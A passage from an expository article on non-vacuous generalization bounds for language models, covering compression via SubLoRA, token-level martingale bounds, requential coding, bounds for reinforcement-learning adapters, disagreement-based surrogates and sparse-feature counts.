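No token now has a probability below α/V, so the loss is at most ln(V/α). The smoothed probability is also at least 1 − α times the original, so smoothing adds at most −ln(1 − α) to the loss on any token. With V = 50,257 and α = 0.01, the loss can't exceed 15.4 nats, and smoothing adds at most 0.01 nats to it. The bound covers the smoothed model, not the original, but a developer could deploy the smoothed model with hardly any drop in quality.

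### From documents to tokens

Lotfi and colleagues handle dependence between tokens by treating each document as one example, whose loss is the average loss on its tokens. Documents drawn independently from a source satisfy the theorem's independence assumption even though the words inside them are related. This makes n much smaller, because OpenWebText, their training corpus, has more than nine billion tokens but only about eight million documents. Limiting the allowance to a tenth of the loss range then requires describing the whole model in at most 230,000 bits, or 29 kilobytes.

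Ordinary compression can't make a language model that small, so Lotfi and colleagues restrict training from the start, with a method called SubLoRA. The network begins with random weights that can be reproduced from a seed. Training can change each weight matrix only by adding a product of two thin matrices, whose entries are computed from a short vector by a fixed random projection. The code therefore has to record only this vector, with its entries rounded to a few levels.

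This gave the first non-vacuous bounds for language models, the largest of which had more than 800 million parameters. Larger models had better bounds, which Lotfi and colleagues present as evidence against the claim that large models are just better at regurgitating their training data. However, these networks were trained under a severe restriction and predict much worse than a normally trained model.

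*Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024), from largely the same group, counts tokens instead of documents. For a fixed model, the difference between the loss on each token and its expected value given the preceding text averages zero, so the running total of these differences is a martingale, like the gambler's fortune in Reeve's proof. Hoeffding's proof needed independence only to split the expectation of a product into n factors. Here we can bound the factors one at a time, starting with the last token. Given the preceding text, that token's factor has an expectation of at most e^(s²Δ²/8), where Δ is the range of the loss. We replace the factor with this bound and repeat for the token before it. This gives the same exponential tail bound as for independent examples, with n equal to the number of tokens.

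With a thousand times as many examples, milder compression is enough, and the method gives non-vacuous bounds for models as large as LLaMA2-70B. However, the bound is now on the average loss over all positions that we would expect if we kept every passage of the training text and redrew only the next token. Unlike a document-level bound, this token-level bound doesn't cover new documents without a further assumption.

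### Using the variation of the loss

The range of the loss is a crude measure, since most tokens have losses far below the maximum. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025), by Finzi and others, replaces the martingale inequality with one that takes the variation into account, much as Bernstein's inequality improves on Hoeffding's. Write C for the description length in nats per training token. Apart from a negligible term for δ, the gap is then at most

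C ln V + (Σ + √2)·√C,

where Σ measures how far the losses stray from what the model itself expects. The vocabulary size now multiplies C instead of √C, which helps when C is small. The table compares the two methods in nats per token for 20 tokens per parameter and V = 50,257. It takes the range to be ln V and uses an invented value of 1 for Σ.

| Bits per parameter | C | Allowance from the range | Allowance from the variation |
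|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.55 | 5.7 | 7.8 |
| 4 | 0.14 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| 1 | 0.035 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| 0.25 | 0.009 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

Guessing has a loss of 10.8 nats, so a model with a training loss of 3 nats gets a non-vacuous bound even at four bits per parameter. Finzi and co-authors used this precision, and rounding a trained model's weights to four bits does little damage. Their certified gap shrinks as models grow, partly because the losses of larger models vary less.

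The gap can't shrink to zero this way, because at four bits per parameter C stays at 0.14 however large the model is. For the gap to vanish, the length of the code must grow more slowly than the number of parameters.

### Coding a model by how it learned

Prequential coding transmits the training data instead of the weights. The receiver starts from the same initial network, decodes each batch, trains on it, and ends up with the same model. The code length of each batch is its log loss under the current model, so with an average loss of 3 nats per token and 20 tokens per parameter, the code takes about 87 bits per parameter, more than the 32 bits it takes to store a parameter uncompressed. Most of those bits record which particular sentences occurred in the data, and the model hardly depends on that.

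Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, avoid paying for the exact sentences. They train two models, a teacher and a student. The teacher learns from real text. The student learns only from text that it generates itself, and the teacher decides which of it the student trains on. Each step works as follows:

1. The student generates a numbered list of candidate batches, using random numbers from a seed that the receiver also has.
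2. The teacher accepts one candidate, by a rule that makes the accepted batch a random draw from the teacher's own distribution.
3. The code records the number of the accepted candidate.
4. The student trains on that batch.

The receiver has the initial student and the seed, and doesn't need the teacher or the real text. It reads the number, regenerates that candidate and trains on it, so its copy of the student stays identical to the sender's.

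A small example shows why this takes few bits. If there are only two possible texts, A and B, the student might generate each half the time, while the teacher would generate A three quarters of the time. The teacher accepts every A and a third of the Bs, so three quarters of the accepted texts are A. The minimum average message length is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between teacher and student, here 0.19 bits, while transmitting a given text drawn from the teacher would take 0.81 bits. If the two models agreed completely, the teacher would accept the first candidate every time. For large batches, the overhead beyond the divergence is negligible.

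The total code length is therefore roughly the sum of the teacher's disagreements with the student over training. It does not depend directly on the number of parameters or on how unpredictable the text is. Qiu and colleagues shorten the code further by averaging the teacher's weights over recent steps, and by occasionally resetting the teacher to the student's weights and retraining it until it recovers its earlier loss.

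With 20 tokens per parameter, Qiu and colleagues' codes take about one bit per parameter or less, and this number falls as a power of model size. Larger models need shorter codes in total to reach the same loss, even when they have about 100 times as many parameters. On web text, with models of up to a billion parameters, their bound is tighter than one for four-bit weights, even though they assume the four-bit model loses no accuracy.

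The smallest gap they report is 0.26 nats, for a model with 247 million parameters. By the formula above, this gap implies a code of less than half a bit per parameter. The model predicts single characters from an alphabet of 96, so uniform guessing would give a loss of 4.6 nats. English tokens in larger vocabularies average roughly four characters, so a gap of 0.26 nats per character corresponds to about one nat per such token.

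The same bound also tracks overfitting. When a model trains repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, its training loss keeps falling, but the code grows faster, so the bound is best after about one pass through the data.

Qiu and colleagues never run the encoder. At one bit per parameter and half a million tokens per batch, a batch takes about 26,000 bits to encode, and finding the right candidate would take around 2^26,000 attempts. They instead draw the batches directly from the teacher and add up the divergences. A student trained this way has the same distribution as one that a real encoder would produce, and they estimate that actual code lengths would differ by less than 1%. This is acceptable because the theorem only requires that a code exists, but the certificate is less direct than a compressed file.

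The code is fixed before the data is seen, as required, because the receiver's procedure uses none of the real text. The guarantee covers the student but not the teacher, which learned from real data. Like every token-level bound, it applies only to new continuations of the training text. It does not cover a chatbot that developers have trained further to follow instructions.

### Models trained by reinforcement learning

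That further training now often uses reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model writes answers to problems, a program checks them, and training makes the answers that pass more likely. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) bound the accuracy of models trained this way. They start from Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with four billion parameters, and count only the bits needed to describe what the training changed.

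Such a model samples its answers, so it can solve a problem once and fail it the next time. Zhu and colleagues separate this randomness from the model. Drawing a token from the model's distribution is equivalent to adding a particular kind of noise to each token's score and picking the token with the highest total. The noise doesn't depend on the model, so we can treat a problem together with its noise as one example and each model as a fixed rule.

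They first train a large adapter, a set of changes to the base model, by ordinary reinforcement learning. A student with a much smaller adapter then learns to imitate the result. The student's adapter has 16 numbers at each of 249 places in the network, 3,984 in all, and fixed random matrices turn these into changes to the weights. Rounding each number to one of five levels finishes the compression. With L for the description length in bits, n training problems, 64 answers per problem and accuracy measured on 4,096 of the problems, the true accuracy is below the measured one by at most

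(1 + 1/√64)·√( (L ln 2 + 2 ln L + ln(3/δ)) / (2n) ) + √( ln(3/δ) / (2 × 4,096) ).

The first term covers the choice of adapter and the randomness of the answers. The second covers measuring accuracy on only part of the training set. The table gives the result for δ = 0.05.

| Domain | Training problems | Adapter in bits | Allowance (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 456,285 | 7,726 | 10.9 |
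| Programming | 504,885 | 3,426 | 7.7 |
| General knowledge | 438,908 | 3,710 | 8.3 |
| Database queries | 2,544,390 | 7,987 | 6.0 |

After subtracting these allowances, the guaranteed accuracy is still 9 to 51 points above the base model's. The students keep 84% to 97% of the accuracy of the models they imitate. Training the small adapter by reinforcement learning, without a teacher, gives guarantees 15 points lower on average.

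The guarantee applies to the compressed student. Zhu and colleagues specify the code carefully and include four bits to account for having tried ten different numbers of rounding levels. The argument is weaker for the base model, which has to be independent of the training problems, because many of those problems come from public collections that existed before Qwen3.5-4B. If the base model had seen some of them, its measured accuracy could be too high.

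The database queries also come in groups, since the 2.5 million questions refer to only 16,583 databases, about 153 questions each. The allowance of 6.0 points is appropriate for new questions about the same databases. A company with its own database would want to know the accuracy on new databases, and replacing n in the formula with the number of databases raises the allowance to about 48 points.

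Zhu and colleagues also give bounds for other domains. A student trained on mathematics has a guaranteed accuracy on general knowledge 25.9 points above the base model's, while one trained on database queries does worse than the base model on mathematics. These are ordinary test-set bounds, which require labelled problems from the new domain. The student was already fixed, so its description length does not appear in them and the compression contributes nothing.

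### From the stand-in to the original

A guarantee for a compressed model can be carried over to the original by measuring how often the two disagree. If the original f is wrong on an input, then either the stand-in h is wrong too or the two give different labels. Therefore

R(f) ≤ R(h) + P(f and h disagree).

Estimating the last term requires fresh inputs but no labels. In *Bound to Disagree*, Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026) use this to certify networks without changing them or their training. The stand-in serves as the surrogate that Negrea and colleagues proposed.

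Using a compressed stand-in gives a bound of 3.5% for a network on handwritten digits with a test error of 0.5%, and a bound of 35.1% for a CIFAR-10 network with a test error of 5.8%. In the CIFAR-10 case, the stand-in has a test error of 15.0% and a bound of 20.2%, and its disagreement with the original network adds another 15 points. The original is probably right and the stand-in wrong in most of these disagreements, but without labels the bound has to count them all as the original's errors.

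The CIFAR-10 stand-in had also trained on half the training set before the compressed part began, and the compressed part barely improved it. The remaining half is therefore almost a test set. Bazinet and colleagues found their tightest bounds, 1.8% and 17.4%, with stand-ins trained on a random subset of the data, and they acknowledge that these are test-set bounds.

They also applied the method to two language models, DistilBERT and GPT-2, fine-tuned to classify product reviews as positive or negative. On a loss with a maximum of 0.18, DistilBERT has a test loss of 0.012 and a bound of 0.059, while GPT-2 has a test loss of 0.010 and a bound of 0.152. GPT-2's bound is higher, despite its lower test loss, because its two-kilobyte stand-in matches it less closely.

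### Counting features instead of weights

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs*, count features of the model's internal activity rather than working with its weights. The features come from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites this activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal freeze both networks, use one set of texts to find which features occur, and measure the loss on 70,000 other sequences of 32 tokens. A hypothesis is a choice of P permitted features from a dictionary of m, and they bound the logarithm of the number of hypotheses by P ln(em/P).

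The bound for Gemma-2B, a Google model with two billion parameters, is 13.6 bits per token, compared with 18.0 for random guessing. For the much smaller GPT-2 Small, it is 14.8 bits, compared with 15.6. The bound includes the measured difference between the original model and the version with features, so it applies to the original model too, but only after heavy smoothing (α = 0.5).

The features contribute less to the explanation than these figures suggest. In Gemma-2B, 16,001 of the 16,384 features are permitted, so choosing them is the same as choosing the 383 to leave out. The exact logarithm of the number of choices is about 1,800, while the formula gives 16,400. With the exact count, the penalty falls from 6.5 bits to 2.2 and the bound falls to about 9.3. If every feature were permitted, there would be only one hypothesis and no penalty. A small penalty here can therefore mean that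 almost the whole dictionary is in use and the explanation is not sparse.

Because both networks are frozen before the evaluation, Hoeffding's inequality for a single hypothesis also applies. It would put the model's true loss within about 0.09 bits of its measured loss on the same 70,000 sequences. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal concede that this bound is tighter, but defend theirs as an account of why the model generalises. They also propose using feature counts to flag unfamiliar inputs. On random tokens, the share of inputs with features outside the permitted set rises sharply and the calculated bound rises to 25–27 bits, worse than guessing. These increases can alert a developer that the inputs have changed, but the guarantee doesn't cover the new inputs.
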